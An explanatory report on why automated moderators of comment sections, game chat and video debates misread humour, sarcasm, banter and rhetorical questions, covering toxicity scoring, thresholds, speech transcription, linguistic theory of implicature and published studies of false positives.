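# Humour, sarcasm and rhetorical questions as sources of error in automated conversation moderators

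## How an automated moderator turns a spoken remark into a sanction

An automated moderator is software that monitors a conversation and enforces rules of conduct by flagging, warning, muting, removing or banning, without a person starting the action. News sites use such software on their comment sections, game companies use it on text and voice chat, and some organisers of public deliberations use it on group video discussions. They use it mainly because of the volume of conversation. Roblox (2025), which runs an online game platform, counted an average of 6.1 billion chat messages and 1.1 million hours of speech a day among its users.

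Automated moderators make mistakes, and indirect language is a likely source of them. Sarcasm means saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, usually to criticise or mock. A rhetorical question makes a point and expects no answer. An automated moderator can mistake sarcasm, a rhetorical question or a joke for an attack on another participant or a departure from the topic. When it flags a legitimate remark, the error is called a false positive.

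The path from a spoken remark to a penalty usually runs like this:

1. A microphone captures the audio.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a written transcript.
3. The system splits the transcript into turns, each one a single contribution by one speaker.
4. A model gives the turn a toxicity score, a relevance score or both.
5. The system compares the score with a threshold, the value at which it acts.
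6. A turn above the threshold gets a flag, a mark that it may break a rule.
7. A person, a vote or a second program decides what to do about the flag.
8. The speaker receives a sanction, which may be a warning, removal of the remark, a mute, ejection or a ban.

Real systems reorder or skip some of these steps. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a video discussion platform at Stanford University that follows them closely but leaves the sanction to human supervisors.

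An invented example shows how this process can go wrong. An online debate has reached the agenda item "Should the region cut its payroll tax?" One speaker argues that hospitals will manage on less money because their staff are devoted. An opponent replies, "Do you think hospitals run on good wishes?" The other participants easily understand this to mean that the cut is a bad idea because hospitals need the money the tax supplies. The remark is a little sharp, but it is an argument about the agenda item.

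### From sound to text

Transcription lets developers reuse classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) built for written text. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) recommends this route for voice chat in games, and *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes it as the standard arrangement in production systems. But the transcript drops most of the prosody (the pitch, timing, loudness and stress of speech). A transcript of the hospital question would probably have every word right, but it would not show whether the speaker was smiling. Speech recognition also gets roughly 8 to 12 percent of words wrong on noisy recordings, according to *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, and these errors pass directly to the text classifier.

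Splitting speech into turns is easy where the platform controls the microphones. On the Stanford platform, a participant clicks a button to speak and by default gets 45 seconds, so the start and end of each turn are clear. With open microphones, the software has to infer where turns begin and end, and silence is the obvious cue. If the debater paused for effect after the word "think", a system that cut at every silence would split the question in two. On its own, "Do you think" looks like a jab at the opponent's intelligence, and "hospitals run on good wishes" asserts the opposite of what the speaker means.

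Some systems don't use a live transcript. According to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), transcribing every conversation would have been too slow and too expensive, so the company trained a model that scores up to 15 seconds of raw audio. Volume and tone can affect the score, but the training labels came from running a text filter over transcripts of recordings, so the same words got the same label whether the speaker was laughing or shouting. Later versions rely less on this method. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech and 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech for the 2026 model.

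### What a toxicity score measures

The best-known scoring tool is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it text and gets back one or more numerical scores. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), but most people in the field still use its definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the discussion.

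Some readers would say the hospital question fits that definition. It attributes a childish belief to the opponent, which is disrespectful on a strict reading, and people in a debate readily call the other side "unreasonable".

The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The score does not measure how bad a remark is, as Rieder and Skop (2021) note in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, citing the service's own documentation. A crude word that nearly everyone finds rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

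Toxicity scores originally come from human ratings. Rieder and Skop report that, for the main toxicity model, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, including some from Wikipedia discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) mentions smaller panels of three to ten raters and explains that if six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6.

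Training then adjusts the model's internal values over a very large set of examples until its output for each comment is close to the label. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used 38 million labelled records for a later version. Developers can also calibrate the output by rescaling it to match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the comments scoring near 0.7 carry the toxic label. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) cites the calibration of an earlier version as the reason for reading the score as a probability.

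A model trained this way measures how closely a comment resembles ones that people have called toxic. Conversation AI, the research effort that produced Perspective, describes the score in these terms and warns that the models will wrongly flag harmless comments that follow the patterns of earlier toxic conversations. Perspective also scores each text by itself, so the model does not receive the claim about devoted hospital staff, without which the hospital question makes little sense.

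A general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the same job from written rules. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) used GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, to label a comment toxic if it was hate speech, offensive or abusive language, propaganda, cyberbullying or cyberaggression, and non-toxic otherwise. The instruction contained no rated example comments, and the model returned a category. An operator can change such a rule by rewriting a sentence, whereas changing what a trained classifier counts as toxic generally takes new ratings. The operator can also put the agenda and the previous turns into the instruction, and could add a line that permits rhetorical questions. Only a test can show whether the model would apply that line correctly.

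The difference is in how the operator specifies the task, and a language model can also produce a score like Perspective's. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gave a language model definitions and worked examples and asked it to estimate the percentage of women who would rate a comment toxic.

Relevance scores, which estimate how closely a remark fits the agenda item, carry a separate risk. The hospital question contains neither "tax" nor "payroll", so a program that mostly compared wording would find almost no overlap with "Should the region cut its payroll tax?" Listeners have to make the link between taxes and hospital budgets themselves. Gelauff and colleagues write that the software on the Stanford platform estimates both toxicity and relevance, but automatically reports a remark only if it has a high toxicity score or contains a forbidden word. Complaints that someone is off-topic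 come from the other participants.

### Threshold and flag

A toxicity score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, and thresholds vary. *RealToxicityPrompts* counts a text as toxic above 0.5. *The Constant in HATE* uses 0.75, following advice in Perspective's documentation. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to a commenting system for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default. A remark that scores 0.7 is therefore toxic under the first threshold and acceptable under the other two.

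Raising the threshold spares more legitimate remarks but lets more abuse through. *ToxBuster* (2023), a study of a classifier for video game chat, measured this trade-off. When 90 percent of its flags had to be correct, the classifier could intercept 5.38 percent of all chat lines. That share fell to 2.07 percent when 99 percent had to be correct, and to 0.81 percent when 99.9 percent did.

Three measures describe such performance:

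False positive rate = legitimate remarks that the system flags ÷ all legitimate remarks

Precision = flagged remarks that really break the rule ÷ all flagged remarks

Base rate = remarks that really break the rule ÷ all remarks

A classifier's false positive rate, the share of legitimate clips it flags, can differ widely from the share of its flags that are wrong, though people often confuse the two. The model card for Roblox's 2026 voice classifier lists its precision in each language with the false positive rate fixed at 1 percent. In English, precision was 68.5 percent, so almost a third of flags were wrong even though the classifier flagged only one legitimate clip in a hundred. Precision ranged from 57.6 percent in Bulgarian to 94.9 percent in Polish.

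The base rate is part of the explanation. When few remarks break the rules, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the legitimate ones can produce a large share of the flags. Roblox's first model did very well on recordings rich in violations, such as those in abuse reports, but the company expected a greater chance of false positives when the same model ran on all voice chat, where violations are rarer. They are presumably rarer still in a moderated debate among people who have agreed to discuss tax policy, though the Roblox figures come from game chat and can't be applied directly to debates.

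### From flag to sanction

A flag only marks a remark as suspect, and a separate step determines what happens to the speaker. On the Stanford platform, a flagged remark triggers a poll of the other participants. Supervisors see the result and can stop the person from speaking for a while or block them altogether. Roblox automates this step, using one model to evaluate the speech and a second to select the consequence. According to Roblox, consequences escalate from a brief warning to loss of voice chat for repeat offenders.

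The system can make two kinds of mistake at this stage. It can misclassify the remark, for example by flagging the hospital question as an insult, which is an error even if the only result is an on-screen warning. It can also classify the remark correctly but punish it too harshly. If the debater had said "You're an idiot, hospitals need money", a flag would be fair, but a permanent ban for a first offence would not. A better classifier does not fix excessive penalties. Milder penalties reduce the harm from each false flag, but not the number of false flags.

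A toxicity score reflects how widely readers would agree that a remark is toxic, but people can easily mistake it for a measure of how serious the remark is. If an operator issues warnings at 0.8 and bans at 0.95, the bans go to the remarks that readers would most agree are toxic, and these may be ordinary swearing.

Conversation AI, which makes Perspective, advises against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggests using it to help human moderators choose what to review. But Perspective only returns scores. As Rieder and Skop point out, each site that uses it decides what happens at a given score.

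### Why live speech is harder than posted comments

A moderation system can hold a written comment before it is posted. In the system that Coral Project documents, a commenter whose text scores above the threshold sees a warning and can rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator, who publishes or rejects it. A false positive therefore causes the writer some irritation and a delay.

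Software can't block a spoken remark before others hear it, because they have already heard it by the time it is scored. Roblox can block a text message within milliseconds, before anyone sees it, but for voice it relies on notifications and penalties after the event, and its classifier takes up to 15 seconds. Computing is only a small part of that time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* reports that transcription and text classification together take about a third of a second or less. The system also needs enough speech to judge, and a human reviewer, where there is one, needs time to listen to the exchange that led up to the remark. A verdict after 15 seconds arrives while the speaker in a 45-second turn is still developing the point, or just after a short reply has ended.

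The speaker cannot edit the remark either, and once muted cannot explain it. If the software silences the debater after the hospital question, the claim that devoted staff will make up for lost money goes unanswered. Roblox allows users to appeal, and a debate platform could do the same, but by the time anyone upheld the appeal, the group would have moved on to the next agenda item.

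## Why jokes, sarcasm and rhetorical questions are hard to classify

If the debater were muted for the hospital question and appealed, the decision would depend on what the debater meant, which the words alone do not settle. Philosophers of language distinguish between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by saying it on a particular occasion. A model that scores transcripts works from the sentence, but a rule against insulting other participants is about what the speaker did.

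### Doing one thing by way of another

In *Indirect speech acts* (1979), the philosopher John Searle starts with the simplest case, in which a speaker means exactly and literally what the sentence means. In hints, insinuations, irony and metaphor, what the speaker means differs from what the sentence means. Searle is most interested in speakers who mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states a wish, and by stating it makes a request. An indirect speech act is one, such as a request, that a speaker performs by performing another, such as a statement.

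Outward behaviour often doesn't show which act a person is performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a deep bow, which could be a mark of respect, a reaction to indigestion or a search for a lost contact lens.

Searle's analysis carries over fairly well to rhetorical questions. "Do you think hospitals run on good wishes?" has the grammar of a request for information. By asking it, the debater asserts that hospitals do not run on good wishes, and by asserting that, objects to the tax cut. The debater may also be criticising the opponent for a careless argument. Only the request shows in the grammar, and it is the one thing the debater does not want. (Someone who says "I want you to do it" normally does want it, so the fit with Searle's example is not exact.)

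Listeners know that the debater wants no answer because the answer is obvious and the debater must know it. They can work out from the previous turn what the implied "no" is aimed at. Timing also helps, since people often keep talking after a rhetorical question without pausing for a reply. A classifier that receives a single turn of text may have learned from its training data that hospitals cost money, but it has neither the previous turn nor the timing.

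### How a listener works out the meaning

Another philosopher, Paul Grice (1975), gives the best-known account of the listener's task in *Logic and Conversation*. He treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each contribution to serve the accepted purpose of the talk at that stage, and he calls this the Cooperative Principle. Its maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

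Grice argues that people in a conversation need to share only an immediate aim, so even a debate can be cooperative. For example, two people can repair a car together even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Grice adds that someone can set the purpose of a conversation at the start by proposing a question for discussion, as an agenda item does. He concedes that the comparison with joint work fits quarrels less well.

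Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that they can't be trying to deceive. The listener then looks for a meaning that would make the remark cooperative. Grice calls a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature, and irony is one of his examples. X, until now a close friend of A, has passed one of A's secrets to a business rival. A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know what happened. They can tell that A does not believe it, and A knows that they can tell. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something else, most obviously the opposite of what the words say.

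Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker instead echoes a thought that someone else has expressed, or might hold, and shows scorn or amusement at it. This suits debates well. If the debater had said "Of course, hospitals run on good wishes", the target would have been the opponent's claim about devoted staff. On their account, a listener has to know what the opponent said to understand the remark, as well as the facts about hospitals that Grice's account already requires.

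Grice lists five things a listener relies on to work out an implicature. The table compares them with the information available to two kinds of moderation software.

| What the listener relies on | A model that scores one remark at a time | A language model that also receives the agenda and earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| The usual meaning of the words, and who or what they refer to | Usual meanings, but often not what "he" or "that" refers to | Mostly both |
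| The Cooperative Principle and its maxims | No explicit place for them | The operator can write them into the instructions |
| The context of the remark, in words and otherwise | None | Earlier words, but no tone, laughter or facial expressions |
| Background knowledge | Whatever the training text taught it | Much more general knowledge, but little about these particular people |
| The fact that speaker and listener share all of this and assume that they do | None | Only what it can infer from the transcript |

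Irony depends on the last row, which is easy to overlook. An audience that had not heard about the betrayal would take "X is a fine friend" as a compliment. A toxicity model also lacks this context and would probably give the sentence a low score. The theory therefore predicts that automated moderators will flag some harmless remarks and miss some sarcastic attacks in polite words.

Grice also observes that an implicature arises from the speaker's act of saying something in particular circumstances, and is not part of what the speaker says. A transcript leaves out most of those circumstances.

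### Insults between friends

In mock impoliteness, the words are hostile but the meaning is friendly, the reverse of "X is a fine friend". The linguist Jonathan Culpeper discussed it in *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness* (1996), within a framework for describing how people attack one another in conversation, which he built as a counterpart to existing theories of politeness.

*Contexts*, a Lancaster University web page on impoliteness, describes a guest who arrived at 7 p.m. for a party that had started at 17.00 and was nearly over. When the guest explained the mistake, the host, a friend, replied "You silly bugger". The guest took no offence. The mismatch between the words and the friendship made the insult harmless, and laughter or a smile often confirms that the speaker is not serious.

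Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025), in *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, explain how listeners can understand an insult as friendly, which the linguist Geoffrey Leech called the Banter Principle. The speaker says something obviously rude and obviously untrue, and the listener concludes that the speaker means something friendly and true. Culpeper and colleagues add that some joking insults are just meant to be funny and carry no hidden compliment, and that people can take offence at teasing even where it is common.

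Their study also shows how much trouble people have interpreting banter from a transcript alone. The three researchers searched an 11.5-million-word collection of everyday British conversation for insulting formulas such as "you" followed by an insulting noun, "shut up" and "get lost", then independently judged 231 of the results. On the first attempt they worked from a spreadsheet that no longer showed who was speaking, and all three had difficulty interpreting some of the lines. They began again with the speakers marked and the surrounding conversation available.

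At least one of the three annotators labelled 38 of the cases as banter, but all three agreed on only 6. They agreed much more on whether a remark was impolite at all, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.41 for banter. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the banter label was optional. Culpeper and colleagues were not surprised by the low agreement on banter, since they could not hear the speakers' tone, see their gestures or know how these people usually talked to one another. A classifier that receives one remark at a time has even less context than they had in the spreadsheet.

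### How a friendly remark gets a high toxicity score

Suppose two old friends take opposite sides in a debate on whether the region should raise its fuel tax. The one arguing for the increase quotes a figure that helps the other side. The other friend laughs and says, "You daft idiot, that's my argument!"

1. Speech recognition writes down the words and drops the laugh.
2. The platform sends the turn to a toxicity model without the turn before it and without any record that the two are friends.
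3. In the model's training data, "you" followed by an insulting adjective and noun appeared mostly in comments that raters had called toxic. The new remark resembles those comments, so the model gives it a high score, say 0.9.
4. The platform's threshold is 0.8, so the remark gets a flag.

Most people who read that sentence on its own would find it rude, and the score estimates their reaction fairly well. Although no component has malfunctioned, the score is a poor guide to how the people in the debate took the sentence.

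Researchers who tried to detect rudeness in speech ran into the problem early. Grewal and Truong (2017), in *On the Challenges of Detecting Rude Conversational Behaviour*, collected 67 short clips from films, television series and celebrity interviews. They defined rude conversational behaviour as verbal insults, raised tones and interruptions, and restricted the definition to English speakers in North America because standards of rudeness differ between cultures. To find the insults they used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each word as separate evidence:

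P(not rude | remark) ∝ P(not rude) × P(word 1 | not rude) × P(word 2 | not rude) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In Grewal and Truong's clips, "stupid" occurred five times in rude phrases and never in harmless ones. Its factor for harmless phrases was therefore zero, which made the whole product zero whatever the other words were. The formula would have classed "I made a stupid mistake" as certainly rude. Grewal and Truong noticed the problem and called for data in which every word appears in both rude and harmless phrases. Current models have far more data and take word order into account, so a single word no longer decides the result by itself, but they still rely largely on wording.

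The classifier does have some reason to rely on wording, though. Culpeper and colleagues argue against the view, held by many linguists, that rudeness lies entirely in the context. They cite evidence that "you" plus a noun tends to sound like an insult even when the noun is neutral, as in "you linguist", or invented. In their own sample, they judged 63.2 percent of the insulting formulas to be impolite.

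More than a third of the 231 cases were not judged impolite, and the 63.2 percent that were is a generous figure, because it includes banter and insults that speakers were only quoting or reporting. At least one of the three judges marked 63 cases as quotation or talk about an insult, and 13 as expressions of disbelief, like "shut up" in reply to a surprising story. The judges found "shut up" impolite about 91 percent of the time, but "get lost" and "get out" only 42 percent. The study took equal numbers of most formulas, so its overall percentage does not describe ordinary conversation, and it did not measure how a classifier would score the same lines. Still, the results suggest that software reacting to the formula alone would flag many remarks that attack nobody present.

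### How a joke ends up off-topic

Relevance is also hard to judge from the words alone. In one of Grice's examples, a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The two remarks share no important word. The answer is relevant because the driver assumes that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell.

A joke stretches the link further. In the fuel tax debate, a speaker claims that the increase will cost nobody anything because companies will absorb it. An opponent replies, "And Santa Claus is picking up the bill." For a listener the steps are roughly these:

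1. The remark is plainly false, and everyone in the debate knows that the speaker knows it.
2. Taken literally, it is also irrelevant, since nobody has mentioned Christmas.
3. The speaker gives no sign of having dropped out of the discussion, so the remark probably has a point that fits it.
4. Santa Claus brings presents that nobody seems to pay for, and the previous speaker has just described a tax that nobody pays.
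5. The opponent therefore means that the claim is a fairy tale and that real people will pay.

This is an argument about the agenda item, and a fairly direct one. A relevance program may take a much shorter route. One common technique turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The program then measures how closely the remark's vector **r** points in the same direction as the agenda item's vector **a**:

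relevance = (**r** · **a**) ÷ (|**r**| × |**a**|)

The resulting score is close to 1 for texts about the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The vector for the Santa Claus remark mostly reflects Santa Claus and paying bills, while the agenda item is about a region and its fuel tax. The score is therefore likely to be low, and if it falls below the operator's threshold, the program reports a digression. Analogies can be misclassified for the same reason. A speaker who says "People bricked up their windows" may be arguing that drivers will find ways to avoid a fuel tax, as British householders once did with a tax on windows.

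Sending the previous turn to the program would supply the link missing from step 4, and a language model's training data probably contains many uses of Santa Claus as a stock figure for wishful thinking. Better software would still need some standard of relevance, and Grice did not offer one. His maxim is "Be relevant", and he writes that it hides questions he finds exceedingly difficult, such as how the focus of relevance shifts during a conversation and how people can legitimately change the subject.

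An example in Grice's "Logic and Conversation" shows why a remark's subject matter can be a poor guide to its relevance. At a genteel tea party, a guest calls Mrs. X an old bag. After an appalled silence, someone else remarks that the weather has been delightful this summer. The second remark is off-topic in its subject matter, but everyone present understands it as a way of telling the guest that the insult was out of place. A moderator would therefore have good reason to allow the remark about the weather.

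### Taking a rhetorical question literally

As well as scoring remarks, some automated moderators manage turns or take part in the discussion, for instance by summarising points or prompting people who have not replied. These systems can misclassify a rhetorical question as a request for information, an error unrelated to toxicity or relevance. The system may then answer the question, giving the group an explanation nobody wanted, or wait for the speaker's opponent to answer. If the opponent moves on to another point, the system records an evasion and issues a reminder or warning, even though the opponent did nothing wrong.

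In 2017, Grewal and Truong considered including refusal to acknowledge the other person, a common form of rudeness. They left it out partly because rhetorical questions do not call for a response, so a program would have to recognise them before it could tell who was being ignored.

The wording of a question gives little help in classifying it. Culpeper and colleagues tried to find hostile or "unpalatable" questions, such as "which lie are you telling me?", by their grammatical form. A search for turns that begin with a question word and end with a question mark returned 7,697 results, and a search for questions that begin with "you" returned 5,055. Very few came from impolite exchanges, and the researchers dropped the category. Hostile questions are not the same as rhetorical ones, but a program that relied on question words and question marks would have little evidence for identifying either.

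A question can be rhetorical and sincere at once. In a debate about a tax cut, someone who asks "Who is going to pay for the hospitals?" is arguing against the cut but would probably welcome a good answer. If the moderator treats every such question as rhetorical, the other debater can avoid answering a fair challenge.

### "Only joking"

An operator can't solve this problem by exempting jokes, sarcasm and rhetorical questions from moderation, because people also use them to hurt each other.

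Lancaster University's *Functions*, another of its pages on impoliteness, describes rudeness that entertains an audience at the expense of a target and calls it "always exploitative to a degree". The audience's laughter may be real even when the target is humiliated. Rhetorical questions can be just as hostile. *Contexts* reproduces an exchange written on a university library desk, in which one student wishes the others luck with their exams and the next replies with two obscene and plainly abusive rhetorical questions, one of them about the first writer's mother.

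Even the hospital question may be a little insulting, because a question with an obvious answer can imply that the other person is too slow to see it. People surveyed for the Lancaster University research used the label "patronising" more than any other for events that had offended them. The same research gives a reason to doubt that a friendly context always prevents offence, because listeners tend to fix on the rude words and take offence without thinking much about why they should not.

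The theory also explains why "only joking" works so well as a cover. Mock impoliteness depends on the speaker not meaning the insult, which other people can't observe directly, so a speaker whose insult is badly received can claim never to have meant it. Veiled threats are deniable for a related reason. Someone who says "Nice house, it would be a pity if anything happened to it" conveys the threat by implicature, and Grice allows that a speaker can cancel some implicatures by adding a further remark, so the speaker can insist that it was a compliment about the house. If the software let jokes through whenever a speaker added "just kidding", abusive speakers would soon learn to add it.

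For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held design workshops with 18 people, including online moderators, experts on cyberbullying and people who had sent abusive messages and regretted it. One expert pointed out that calling a friend "bitch" gives no offence, whereas saying it to a stranger does much more harm. The moderators wanted members of a group, for example on an LGBT+ forum, to be free to use toxic language as humour that builds solidarity, but they also saw the harm in giving white supremacists the same freedom. The workshops were small and dealt with written messages, but the problem is not limited to text. The operator has to decide whose jokes to protect, and cannot do so from the wording alone.

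Mock impoliteness is easier to judge in a debate among strangers. It gets much of its meaning from an existing friendship, so a claim of banter is less credible when the speaker insulted someone they met ten minutes ago. To use this, a moderator would need a record of which participants know each other, and most platforms don't have one.

### What theory predicts and what it leaves open

If these accounts are right, errors should be most common where the words differ most from what the speaker means. Software that scores single remarks should over-flag friendly insults and miss sarcasm in polite language. Groups whose members know each other well should get more false flags than groups of strangers, because they exchange more mock insults. Giving the software the previous turns should help most with rhetorical questions, analogies and replies like the one about Santa Claus, where the missing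 context is usually something another participant has just said. It should help less with banter, which depends on friendship and tone of voice.

The theory doesn't predict the size of any of these effects, such as how often debaters joke or what share of their jokes a particular system flags. It also leaves open whether software has to reason like a listener to reach the same result. Grice requires only that a listener could work out an implicature by argument, and accepts that people often grasp it by intuition. A model trained on enough conversation may likewise recognise "And Santa Claus is picking up the bill" as a familiar kind of retort without working through the argument.

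Moderation errors are also hard to measure. To count false positives, researchers need to know which remarks were legitimate, but the three linguists who read the British conversations all agreed on only 6 of 38 possible cases of banter. If a test takes its correct answers from people reading transcripts, its results will have some of the same uncertainty. The people who were in the conversation may be more reliable judges, but few datasets include their opinions.

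## Tests on written comments

Most measurements of how moderation software treats indirect language come from written comments, which researchers can easily collect by the thousand and run through a classifier. The researchers usually set out to measure toxicity or hate speech, and come across jokes, sarcasm and rhetorical questions when they read through the software's mistakes.

### Scores compared with people's ratings

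Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, compared Perspective's toxicity scores with ratings from 17,280 people in the United States. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Each participant rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and each comment received five ratings. The researchers treated a comment as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or higher, and as flagged by Perspective if its score was above 0.75.

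| Perspective score | Comments on which Perspective and the raters agreed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 81% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 51% |

Perspective classed every comment scoring above 0.8 as toxic, but the raters agreed on only 37% of those scoring between 0.8 and 0.9. An operator who used the Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 on comments like these would mostly stop comments that the typical rater found slightly toxic at worst. The disagreement is partly due to the researchers' strict standard for toxicity, since many "slightly toxic" comments would still meet Perspective's own definition.

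Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute the usual reading of a score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, they write, the company normalised the scores against a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real discussion resembles. If that is right, a score has to be corrected for how common toxic comments are on a particular site:

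real odds that a comment is toxic = (score ÷ (1 − score)) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, an even chance. (The formula assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the site look like those in Jigsaw's collection.)

To find out what caused the largest disagreements, two coders read the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective had most overrated, compared with the participants' ratings, and the 100 it had most underrated. Of the overrated comments, 82 percent contained profanity that had not bothered the participants. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all five participants who rated it found it not at all toxic. Another 6 percent were ordinary complaints, such as "Song sucks", and 4 percent used a negative word for emphasis, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing".

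The 82 percent figure describes a hundred extreme cases, so it does not show what share of all Perspective's false positives involve swearing, or how often the software flags comments that contain swear words. Kumar and colleagues do not list sarcasm or rhetorical questions among the causes. The affectionate "stupid" is the closest example to the friendly insults that theory predicts the software will misread.

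The study's design would have hidden many misread jokes anyway. Like Perspective, the raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and the researchers concede that raters may be unable to tell a toxic comment from a sarcastic or joking one without that context. If the software and the raters both mistook a joke for an insult, the study counted this as agreement rather than an error.

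Of the underrated comments, 39 percent attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and 17 percent were political messages. Perspective also missed profanity when the spelling changed. It scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21, but at 0.93 with spaces between the words.

### When raters disagree

The five raters gave identical ratings to only 15 percent of the comments. One Twitter user had mocked another as "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found this very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic, and one not toxic at all. Even when all five agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose identical categories of toxicity, such as insult or threat, only 0.4 percent of the time.

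These figures overstate disagreement in ordinary conversation because Kumar and colleagues sought out contested comments. In their pilot survey, raters agreed least about comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, so they drew half of the final collection from that range.

Raters disagreed partly because of who they were. Other things being equal, the odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content. People who had only seen others attacked were less likely to call a comment toxic, with 0.78 times the odds. Men and women did not differ significantly.

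Disagreement of this kind puts a ceiling on what any classifier can achieve. Let *p* be the share of people who find a remark toxic. The software gives one verdict on the remark, so the most people it can agree with is the larger group:

best possible agreement with individual judgements = average over all remarks of max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose that people are unanimous about 50 remarks and split three to two on another 50. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match (50 × 1 + 50 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 80 percent of individual judgements, and no classifier could do better. Jokes are likely to be among the remarks people disagree about, as banter was for the three linguists who read British conversations.

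Kumar and colleagues tried to get around the ceiling by giving each participant a personal threshold. Accuracy in predicting which comments a participant wanted to avoid rose from 37 percent with one common threshold to 68 percent. Separate thresholds for demographic groups, such as age groups, helped much less. Personal thresholds suit someone filtering their own feed, where a bad setting affects nobody else. In a debate, the whole group either hears the speaker or doesn't, so the moderator has to make one decision for everyone, and some participants will think it wrong.

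### Friendly sarcasm on Wikipedia

One study caught a toxicity model misreading friendly sarcasm. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, looked for civil discussions that ended in a personal attack. They searched the pages where Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss articles, and used Perspective to find candidate conversations in which every comment scored below 0.4 until one scored 0.6 or more. Two members of the team worked at Jigsaw.

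When the researchers read a first sample themselves, they found several comments that Perspective had marked as toxic but that were clearly sarcastic or self-deprecating. In these real discussions between people working on a shared task, some writers seemed to use aggressive or foul language to strengthen the friendly mood, which is mock impoliteness. The researchers called these cases false positives, but their inspection was informal and they did not report how many they found.

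Their later figures do not fill that gap. The search produced 3,218 conversations that Perspective marked as turning toxic. Paid annotators read each one in full, and in only 435 (14 percent) did all three see a personal attack on another participant. The other 86 percent were not all false positives, because the annotators had to be unanimous and the attack had to target someone in the conversation. The second condition excluded insults aimed at groups and vandalism such as "Wikipedia SUCKS!". The filter also removed comments that people could fairly read either way. For example, one editor wrote that Wikipedia has to document things that have attracted attention, however ridiculous editors find them, which could be an insult to the things documented or a statement of policy.

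### Sentences built in pairs

Comments from real sites rarely come with a clear correct label, so some researchers write their own test comments. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short sentences for testing software that detects hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. The set includes 1,165 harmless sentences, each written as a close contrast to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Software that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept only those for which at least four confirmed the intended label.

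In December 2020 they ran the sentences through Perspective, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. It classified 89.5 percent of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2 percent of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 51.8 percent. Results varied greatly with the kind of sentence:

| Harmless sentences | Example or description | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
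| Swearing that attacks no group | Wishing, with an expletive, to get out of a place | 98.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | A speaker proudly applying a slur to themselves | 28.4% |
| Objecting to hate speech without quoting it | "You have to stop calling [a group] disgusting." | 18.4% |
| Objecting to hate speech by quoting it | "Statements like '[a group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [member of a group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

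The result for swearing appears to contradict Kumar and colleagues' finding because the two teams used different scores from the same service. The general toxicity score responds to profanity, whereas the identity attack score measures hostility towards a group. An operator who wants to tolerate swearing among friends can therefore avoid many false flags by using the identity attack score, but this does not help a speaker who quotes an insult to object to it.

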